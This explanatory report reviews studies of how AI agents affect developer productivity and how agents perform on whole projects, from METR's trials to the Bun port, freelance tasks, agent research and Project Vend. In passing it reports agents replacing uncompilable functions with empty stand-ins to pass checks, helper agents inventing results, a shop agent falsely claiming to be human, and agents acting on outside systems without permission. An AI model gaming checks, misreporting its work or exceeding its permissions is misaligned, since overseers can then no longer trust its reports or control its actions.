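When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, when these models were among the best available. Developers earned $150 an hour and reported their own working time, including time spent on corrections after another contributor reviewed the code.

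They completed 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. Including F corrects for difficulty. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106, and they took 34% longer in the raw data. After the correction, AI increased the time by e^β − 1 = 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

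That interval only just excludes zero, and it is somewhat wider if the developers are also treated as a random sample. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' own reports and 25% by recording length, so it doesn't depend on self-reported times. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI. In 16% of the labelled recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, the developer never prompted a model. If allowing AI made no difference to those tasks, the rest took about 23% longer.

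### Felt speed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. Outside experts predicted larger reductions, averaging 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, later believed they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. METR (2025) explained a month later that it had considered emphasising only the gap between the developers' estimates and their actual times, and not whether AI had made them faster or slower.

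If other developers misjudge their speed by the same factor (119/80, or about 1.5), those who report that AI saves them a third of their time are actually saving no time. The factor may well differ elsewhere, but the trial is a good reason not to treat reported speed-ups as measurements.

The developers had some sense of where AI would help. It didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and it slowed them down more on tasks where they expected to save less. Someone deciding which tasks to hand to an agent may therefore rank them sensibly but overestimate the benefit of each.

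One participant maintained jsdom, a JavaScript project that imitates most of a web browser, and used AI on nine tasks. For one, Cursor's agent had to write tests for a long list of known bugs. The maintainer expected this to take an hour, but it took 4 hours and 20 minutes. The agent ignored conventions it could have copied from neighbouring files, such as linking each test to the bug report, and it invented new examples instead of reproducing the reported bug. With a more detailed prompt, it wrote three or four good tests in a row, then made bizarre mistakes until the maintainer restarted the session.

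The maintainer enjoyed this work more than writing nearly identical tests by hand, but didn't think it was faster. Others in the trial also said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor afterwards. A tool that makes work more pleasant may also make it feel faster.

### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing nothing visible on the screen. Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. On a 119-minute task, that is about 11 minutes of checking and cleaning up and 5 of waiting, so AI shortens the task only if it saves more than 16 minutes of other work plus the time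 spent on prompts.

The researchers also examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and unclear evidence on the other ten.

| Supported cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Too much confidence in AI | Developers expected to save time, and still believed they had saved it afterwards |
| Familiarity with the code | The slowdown was greater on types of task that the developer knew well |
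| Large, complex projects | Developers reported that AI did worse there and sometimes changed unrelated code |
| Unreliable output | Developers accepted less than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes |
| Unwritten knowledge | Developers reported that AI didn't know, for example, which odd-looking line had to stay for the sake of older data |

Familiarity, project size and unwritten knowledge all relate to context that the developer has and the AI lacks. An experienced maintainer already knows where a change belongs and which exceptions matter, so they have to explain this to the AI or correct its mistakes afterwards. AI helped more when the developer also lacked relevant knowledge. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change) estimated that a task involving them would have taken three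 hours longer without AI.

The data were evidence against some explanations, including that developers used outdated models or were unfamiliar with the Cursor editor. It is unclear whether developers did more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast time, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and the additional code may just have been wordier. With only 246 tasks, comparisons between subgroups are imprecise, and Becker and colleagues describe the whole analysis of causes as speculative.

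### Reconciling the slowdown with benchmark scores

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, while the tasks in the trial took two hours on average. With β = 1 in METR's success curve, that horizon implies a 33% success rate on two-hour tasks. A model that fails two times out of three can easily waste more time than it saves, so the trial conflicts less with the benchmark than it first seems to. But the developers could give the model smaller parts of a task, guide it, or do the work themselves. There are three possible explanations for why this didn't make them faster.

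The trial may have understated what AI could do. Cursor normally had the model produce only a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) per request, and running many attempts in parallel and choosing the best might have worked better. Willison's main objection, in a blog post about the trial titled *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, is that working well with AI takes a lot of practice, and 56% of the developers had never used Cursor before.

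Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead researchers, replied that developers in some earlier studies had no more experience with their tools and were still faster. He added that heavy users of AI may become worse at working without it, which would increase the measured uplift even if they worked no better with AI. The data offer little support for a learning effect during the first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer known to have more than 50 hours, whom Willison cites, seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. But a second developer later reported more than 100 hours, and including that developer's tasks reduces the estimated speedup to roughly zero. Rush agreed that skills which take hundreds of hours to learn could still matter.

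Benchmarks may overstate how useful AI is because they score code with automated tests, while the developers' code had to satisfy reviewers. METR suggested in August 2025 that this difference contributed to the slowdown. METR (2026) found, with later models, that maintainers reject many patches that pass automated tests.

METR's estimates of repair time suggest that checking an agent's code also slows developers down. For two of the trial's projects, METR estimated that a person could finish an agent's attempt in about half the time it would take to write the change from scratch, but the developers in the trial became slower. METR's staff could compare each attempt with the finished human version, while a developer working on a new task has to find the problems in the agent's code without that reference before fixing them.

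(c) Benchmarks and the trial may cover different work. In a talk written up by AI Engineer, a developer conference, Joel Becker pointed out that benchmarks often use contained environments with little need to coordinate with people. He said field experiments complement them by covering work that arises naturally for people who already know the code. METR also bases its horizons on how long tasks take newcomers, who took at least five times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If that ratio also held in the trial's projects, a task that took one of their experienced developers two hours would take a newcomer at least ten, far beyond the model's one-hour horizon.

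METR's August 2025 test of an agent on issues from two of these projects suggests that scoring is a better explanation than missing context. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, about what its time horizon predicts from the time maintainers would need. If newcomers would need five times as long, a prediction based on their time would be only 13%. So the agent's lack of context apparently didn't make it much worse at getting the code to work, though it may have contributed to other faults. But these two projects were unusually well documented and all their discussions were public, so missing context may have mattered more in the others.

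All three explanations could be true at once. Becker and colleagues expected AI to help more in new or unfamiliar projects, and thought more reliable models might soon make even these developers faster.

### The repeat with newer tools

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. According to METR (2026), the trial covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

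| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The last two intervals include zero, so neither group's result shows on its own that AI saved time. A rough pooling of the two gives −6%, with an interval from −16% to +5%. The small result for new developers is surprising because the first trial suggested that AI would help more in smaller and newer projects.

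METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

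An invented example shows how each of these decisions reduces the estimated benefit. Five developers have ten tasks each, and every task takes 100 minutes without AI. For four developers, AI saves 10% of the time on seven tasks and 80% on the other three. For the fifth, it saves 60% on all ten tasks.

| Work that the trial covers | Estimated change in time |
|---|---|
| All tasks of all five developers | −37% |
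| The fifth developer refuses to take part | −31% |
| The others also withhold their three best tasks for AI | −10% |
| They also abandon unexpectedly long tasks without AI, so the rest average 90 minutes | 0% |

The coin flip can't correct for refusals or withheld tasks, because people make those decisions before it happens. It makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but the result applies only to submitted tasks. Abandoning tasks after the coin flip is worse, because then even those two groups are no longer comparable.

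Agents that run in the background also make time hard to measure. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task would have taken an hour by hand. If the developer records the full hour, AI seems to save no time, even though the task took only 20 minutes of the developer's attention, 67% less than by hand. But recording only those 20 minutes may overstate the benefit, because switching between tasks also takes time.

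METR nonetheless believes that developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year earlier. The raw estimates had moved from a slowdown towards a speed-up, developers' choices probably made those estimates understate AI's benefit, and conversations with participants also suggested an improvement. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the newer models seem to cause "material acceleration", but the more detailed account calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

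Developers' reluctance to work without AI doesn't necessarily mean that AI speeds them up. Most participants in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down on average, so people may want AI because it makes work easier. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept restrictions on AI use.

The evidence that AI became more helpful between the two trials is stronger than the evidence for a speed-up at any one date. Returning developers took 0.82 times as long with AI as without it, compared with 1.19 times in the original trial. The ratio fell by 31%, with an interval of roughly 5% to 50% if the two estimates are independent. This figure is inexact because it compares ten returning developers with the original 16. Still, it suggests that AI became more useful even to people who knew their projects well.

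### Twice as many pull requests at one company

Studies of output avoid the problem of finding developers who will work without AI, because they follow people who start using it at different times. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before merging it.

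The researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they first used AI, and compared that change with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. For example, suppose a developer goes from 10 to 14 pull requests a month (a ratio of 1.4) while those colleagues go from 10 to 12 (a ratio of 1.2). The estimated effect of AI is then 1.4/1.2, or about 17% more pull requests.

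He and colleagues found an increase of about 12% when developers started using AI, and a further increase as they gained experience. The company reached its goal in April 2026, ten months after announcing it. Working more days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were also larger, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. But AI can write longer code for the same function, as Becker and colleagues had warned, so the larger size doesn't prove that each pull request contained more useful work.

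The gains were larger in projects started since 2022, and AI made hardly any difference in older ones. This matches the 2025 trial, in which experienced developers worked on large, old codebases. Gains were similar for junior and senior developers, so the age of the code may matter more than the developer's general experience.

Reviewing became a bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews soon covered more of them than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed or had to fix didn't rise, which suggests that quality held up during the study. But the study ended in April 2026, so it couldn't capture problems that appear only after years of maintenance.

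AI use was not randomly assigned in this study, and the most productive developers adopted it early. The comparison removes stable differences between people, but developers may also have used AI more when they had more work to do. The number of pull requests was also an official target, which gave everyone a reason to increase it. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what a typical company would see.

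### From commits to releases

Productivity gains in writing code may shrink before they reach the software's users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each new user of an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. This avoids comparing the new user with people who may have been using AI privately.

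The table shows the cumulative effect on commits as developers adopted each generation of tools.

| Tools adopted | Increase in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Plus agents that work alongside the developer | 140% |
| Plus agents that work independently on a task | 180% |

With all three, the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases (versions packaged for users) rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. New apps became more common, but their total use in the first three months after launch didn't rise.

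The explanation that the researchers propose is that people still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value below 1 means that each is much less useful without the other. If both have equal weight, output at one stage of the work is

Y = (½C^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

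C is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent handling it. Both start at 1, so output, Y, does too. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are just an illustration, but at this elasticity more code alone can't raise output without limit, whatever the weights.

The drop from commits to releases doesn't directly measure how much AI work fails, because one release can contain more features than before and teams may publish updates on a fixed schedule. The additional apps may attract few users because they are poor or because people need time to discover them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. They also compared developers before and after adoption, but people may adopt an AI tool just as they start an ambitious project. Matching developers by earlier activity reduces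 this problem but can't rule it out.

### What uplift says about autonomy

All these studies measure people with tools, whereas a time horizon measures how often an agent succeeds alone. In a simple model, a developer first lets an agent try each task. Prompting, waiting and checking take c minutes. If the agent fails, the developer discards its work and does the task by hand in T minutes. With a success rate of p, the expected time with AI is

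c + (1 − p)T

If c is the time spent using the agent, T is the time the task takes by hand, and p is the agent's success rate, using AI changes the total time by c/T − p as a fraction of T. AI therefore saves time only if p is greater than c/T. If using the agent takes 40 minutes on a task that takes two hours by hand, it has to succeed more than a third of the time.

The 19% slowdown in the 2025 trial is compatible with agents that have very different success rates. If a two-hour task still takes the developer the full two hours whenever the agent fails, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time produces this slowdown when using it takes 59 minutes per task, as does one that succeeds 60% of the time when using it takes 95 minutes. The trial therefore shows that supplying context, waiting and checking took more time than the agents saved, but not how long a task the agents could have finished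 alone.

Uplift can also improve without a longer time horizon. If the agent that succeeds 30% of the time needs only half as much of the developer's time, the 19% slowdown becomes a saving of about 5%. Running agents in the background could have this effect, because waiting for them would then take up almost none of the developer's time. The improvement between METR's two trials may therefore reflect better models, better ways of using them, or both, so it can't be converted into a doubling time for messy work.

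Uplift is also a poor predictor of how well an agent works unsupervised. In the trials, the developer could explain an unwritten rule, stop a bad attempt or take over. An agent working alone has to discover unwritten rules and notice its own mistakes. To estimate its time horizon on the same tasks, researchers would have to record whether its work was acceptable before anyone helped, across tasks of many different lengths.

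## Agents given whole projects to carry out

In METR's trials, developers could step in whenever the AI went wrong. In other experiments, people gave agents an entire project and judged the finished product. All of these projects were real, meaning somebody had paid for the work or had a use for it, but some were much messier than others. Coming from real life is only one of the 16 signs of messiness on METR's list, so a real project can be nearly as clean as a benchmark task. Comparing cleaner and messier real projects therefore helps show whether agents struggle with real work in general or only with messy work.

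| Project | What defined a good result | How agents could check their work | Other people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porting a program to another programming language | The old program | A compiler and more than a million automatic checks | One engineer, who supervised |
| Freelance commissions | A client's written brief | Comparing the result with the brief | None |
| Research questions | The standards of a scientific conference | Reviews by AI models | Researchers, mostly as judges at the end |
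| A small shop | Profit | Sales and the cash balance | Customers, some of whom tried to trick the agent |

### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026), who wrote the original version, describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines of its Zig code into Rust in 11 days. Zig leaves it to programmers to release memory that a program no longer needs, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

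The old program settled almost every question about what the new one should do. Sumner wanted a mechanical translation with the same architecture and as few changes in behaviour as possible, so an agent that was unsure could look at the old file. Bun's tests didn't depend on the language the program was written in, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. The Rust compiler also gave the agents feedback, at one point reporting about 16,000 errors, which they used as a to-do list.

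Sumner ran about 50 workflows. Each repeated the same loop for one kind of job, such as translating files or fixing failed tests. One copy of Claude did a piece of work, at least two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once.

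Sumner, the engineer, made the decisions that the old program didn't determine. He chose to rewrite everything at once rather than in stages, spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and changed the workflows when something went wrong. For example, agents sharing a copy of the code ran commands that interfered with each other's work, so he banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents swapped empty stand-ins for the functions that didn't compile. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging the result, he checked that the tests were really running.

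Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours in total. That is far longer than any time horizon METR has measured, but only about four hours per file. Like METR's example of a thousand maths problems, much of the port consisted of short tasks that different people could have done in parallel. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and β = 1 succeeds on 91% of clean four-hour tasks. It would get about 130 of the 1,448 files wrong on the first attempt and would have almost no chance of getting them all right. The port was feasible because the compiler and the tests showed the agents where the errors were.

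Some errors got past these checks. By July, users and developers had found 19 things that worked in the old version but not in the new one, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list was inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the update happened while developers were testing but not for users. In another, an agent had left a provisional number in the code, which lowered the limit on stored long file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached the new limit and crashed.

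The port is a single success, reported by someone who works for the company that sells the model, and failed attempts at similar projects may never become public. But the result is in use. Sumner writes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June 17, and Willison (2026) found the version number of the unreleased Bun in his own installation. The model use before the merge cost about $165,000 at list prices. Agents can thus sometimes do real work on a large and complicated program when a good specification already exists, although an experienced engineer still had to define the tasks and notice when agents were passing a check without doing the work.

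### Freelance commissions

Clients usually describe what they want in a brief and judge the result themselves, since few can supply a working copy. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 such projects to measure how much freelance work agents can do from start to finish. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, jewellery designs, music editing, games and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the finished product. The projects had taken a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

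Three evaluators compare each AI product with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects where most evaluators judge its product at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring guides, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, just as code can pass its tests and still be unfit to merge.

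The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this doesn't show how reliably they recognise the rare acceptable product. Two people who each accepted 3% of the products at random would also agree 94% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI products became more complex.

Automation rates ranged from 0.8% to 2.5% in the first results, from October 2025, and have risen considerably since. The table shows some of the scores on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard as of July 2026.

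| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 21%. Part of the increase comes from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest three models could work for up to 24 hours on each project and use more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the product as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. Without scores for older models under the same conditions, nobody can say how much of the improvement comes from the models.

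Progress on these freelance projects was not obviously slower than on clean tasks. Between the first results and Fable 5, the odds of success rose 7.3-fold, from 0.026 to 0.188. That is 2.9 doublings in about eight months, or one roughly every 2.8 months. With β = 1, the odds of success on a clean task double as fast as the horizon, roughly every 3.6 months. But the first score represents only six successful projects, and the changes in set-up probably made progress look faster than it was.

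In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues grouped the reasons for rejection in about 400 evaluations. A product could have several faults.

| Fault | Share of AI products |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between parts | 14.8% |

Some of these failures were crude. A client who had asked for an eight-minute video got one that lasted eight seconds, and a house changed its appearance from one picture to the next. Many failures occurred because agents couldn't check and fix their own work, especially when this required looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. Agents did best at tasks such as separating a singer's voice from the music, designing logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

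Newer models make subtler mistakes. Fable 5 designed a much better engagement ring than earlier models did, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for a professional piece. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no textures.

A fault like this is hard to find automatically, because an automated judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and adjusted it until its acceptance rate on four earlier agents matched that of human evaluators. For GPT-5.5, it accepted 17.9% of the products, or about 43, while people accepted 15, so at least 28 or so of its acceptances were wrong. It still ranked the models in almost the right order, so it is useful for comparing models but not for estimating how much work they can do.

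Time horizons describe this kind of work poorly. On freelance projects, agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, when the work had taken the human professional longer. Fable 5 and its competitors can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. In SWE-Lancer, with pay as a proxy for length, o1's success rate had no significant correlation with pay. These results resemble the model in which an agent can't do some tasks at any length. If that model is right, agents progress by learning to do new kinds of work, and a gap factor in hours can't express how far behind they are.

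The low scores are also weak evidence about messiness. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client, cooperating with a team or waiting for results, and made sure the brief and files contained everything necessary. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't imply that agents could automate whole professions. Agents failed at most of this work even though nobody changed the brief halfway through. Their lack of skill with images, sound and 3D models, and their lack of ways to check the result, explain these failures better than any factor on METR's list that involves other people.

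### Research questions without a known answer

A freelancer's brief describes the finished product, but a researcher also has to decide what would count as an answer and whether an approach is worth continuing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about language models' personas and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for the conference.

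Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had five days and $3,000 to spend on the language model. It could also rent graphics processors, search the web and delegate work to further agents. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents no hints about promising approaches, but they extended the deadline by a day, repaired a fault in the software that ran the agents and asked for a more readable final version.

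The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, because the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from them.

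The agents made their decisive mistakes early. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The one working on tables tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, discarded them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days defending the claim that no such method could work. A reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail.

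Weak feedback was part of the problem, but the agents also made poor use of the feedback they got. An AI reviewer read the drafts repeatedly and never accepted one, and its last reviews contained many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They treated serious objections much like minor ones, and neither started over with a new approach, although both ended with more than half their language-model budget unspent.

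A critic did help agents on freelance projects, perhaps because clients usually object to things the agent can correct, such as the design of a ring's prongs. A research agent told that hand-picked examples can't answer its research question, however, has to find better data or give up its conclusion. The research agents had this objection in writing and could have started again, but they didn't come up with a better plan.

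The agents also lost track of some of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review, and one agent never used the paid review service that Kirgis and colleagues had told it to use. The researchers found no sign that the agents had falsified results to make them more attractive. Helper agents did invent or misrepresent a result in five cases, but the main agent noticed each time.

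To find out whether the software around Opus 4.8 was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent, Codex. The agent found a real dataset, which was a clear improvement, but its experiments were also too small and contributed nothing new. This time it spent too fast, using up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, with only a few hundred dollars left for writing.

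These runs can't show whether the agents failed because the project was messy or because it was long. Suppose the question would take a researcher three working months, or about 500 hours. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and β = 1 would succeed on only 7% of clean tasks that long, so two failures would be expected even if the project weren't messy. How the runs failed is more informative than their scores. The agents abandoned their best ideas in the first 14 hours, which would have been less likely if errors had simply accumulated over a long project. An agent with a similar set-up, running the older Claude Opus 4.6, had already built and released an iPhone app on its own. That project also required many steps of real engineering, but it was much easier to tell when the app was finished.

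The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them stricter. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. These caveats do not make the papers good, but two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed at research.

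### A shop with real customers

The research agents mostly worked undisturbed, whereas a shopkeeper has to deal with people whose goals differ from the shopkeeper's. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius was instructed to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers through the company's chat.

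Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, far below cost. At one point Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

The second phase, reported in December 2025, was more successful. The shop got newer models and better tools, including software for keeping track of customers. Anthropic also added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. According to Anthropic, weeks with a loss became rare. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal hurdles and manipulation by people remained significant problems.

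Vending-Bench poses a similar task in a simulated business without real customers, and even capable models sometimes get stuck. The decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Wang and colleagues studied the failed runs and attribute them to misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders and repeated loops. An agent can therefore make serious mistakes running a shop even when nobody is trying to mislead it.

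Comparing the two gives a rough idea of which errors the real setting adds.

| Source of the error | In the simulation | In the real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of a long task | Forgotten orders and repeated loops | A false belief about being human |
| People | Nobody chats with the agent to get a discount | Employees persuaded it to sell at a loss |
| Prices | The agent has to set sensible prices | It also has to defend them against customers who bargain |
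| Changing circumstances | The rules of the simulation limit what can happen | Unusual requests and legal problems arose |

The errors in the last three rows involve features on METR's list, such as opponents who exploit weaknesses and surroundings that change. Better memory or more careful planning would be least likely to prevent these errors. Discounts are often sensible, so a program can't simply block them all, and the agent has to judge whether a particular customer is taking advantage of it at a particular price. An unfamiliar environment doesn't by itself stop agents, since some agents being tested in 2026 acted on outside systems without permission.

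The move from losses to profit counts against the idea that real customers impose a failure rate that no agent can reduce. But Anthropic changed the models and tools together and kept adjusting the set-up, so some of the improvement came from people who noticed problems and redesigned the business, much as Sumner changed his workflows. Nobody gave a human shopkeeper the same machines and customers, so there is no human baseline to show how far behind the agents were.

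Profit is also a more lenient test than the others, because a shop can make up for a bad sale with good ones, while a commission or a paper fails if one part of it is bad enough. In an invented example, a shop earns $1 on each of the 100 snacks it sells a week and loses $60 on each tungsten cube that customers trick its agent into selling at a loss. The shop loses $20 a week if it sells two cubes and makes $40 if it sells one, so it can become profitable even though the agent still falls for the same trick every week.

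## Laboratories' records of research tasks given to agents

Measuring how fast agents are improving at messy work takes many tasks over many months, which a handful of projects can't provide. AI laboratories have records on this scale because their staff give agents research work every day. OpenAI published figures on how often these tasks succeed on September 6, 2026, and an update on November 18. Nobody prepared these tasks for a test, so a researcher may have left out something that everyone on the team knows, or asked for something that turned out to be impossible.

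### How OpenAI counts a success

For the September figures, OpenAI had an AI agent classify task outcomes. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need, which makes the results roughly comparable with a time horizon. The tasks came from anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These tasks are probably messier than average, because weak feedback can make an outcome hard to determine. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes and agents succeed at 46% of the other 70. If they succeeded at only 20% of the uncertain ones, their overall success rate would be 38%.

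The September post also reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents had succeeded at 40% of such tasks, counting those with human help, they would have completed fewer than 20% unaided. In November, OpenAI described its results as tasks that agents complete "on their own". Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, notes that the November report also used an updated method, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series.

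| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. But OpenAI warned that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

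### Monitoring runs and writing code

Success rates differ more between kinds of work than between March and October. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's November report, two of them through the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
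| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for three broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

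Agents aren't consistently better at work that a program can check. A program can test whether a serving system returns the right output and how quickly, yet agents fail at serving code more often than at anything else in the table. They do much better at communication, which is hard to score automatically. One possible reason is that serving code has to fit into a large existing system, so it requires more context. The classifier may also be more likely to accept a plausible message than code that has to run.

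Task length could matter too. The odds of success are 11 times higher for monitoring than for serving code. With β = 1, making a task 11 times as long cuts the odds by the same factor, so length could account for the whole difference if monitoring tasks typically took a human 15 minutes and serving-code tasks nearly three hours. To separate the effect of length from that of the kind of work, OpenAI would need to publish success rates for each kind of work within each band of length.

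OpenAI's warning about delegation matters because success rates differ so much between kinds of work. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and serving code, and agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success rises from 30% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved. Something like this may have happened. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, OpenAI saw notable increases in technical help and monitoring, which have the two highest success rates in the table.

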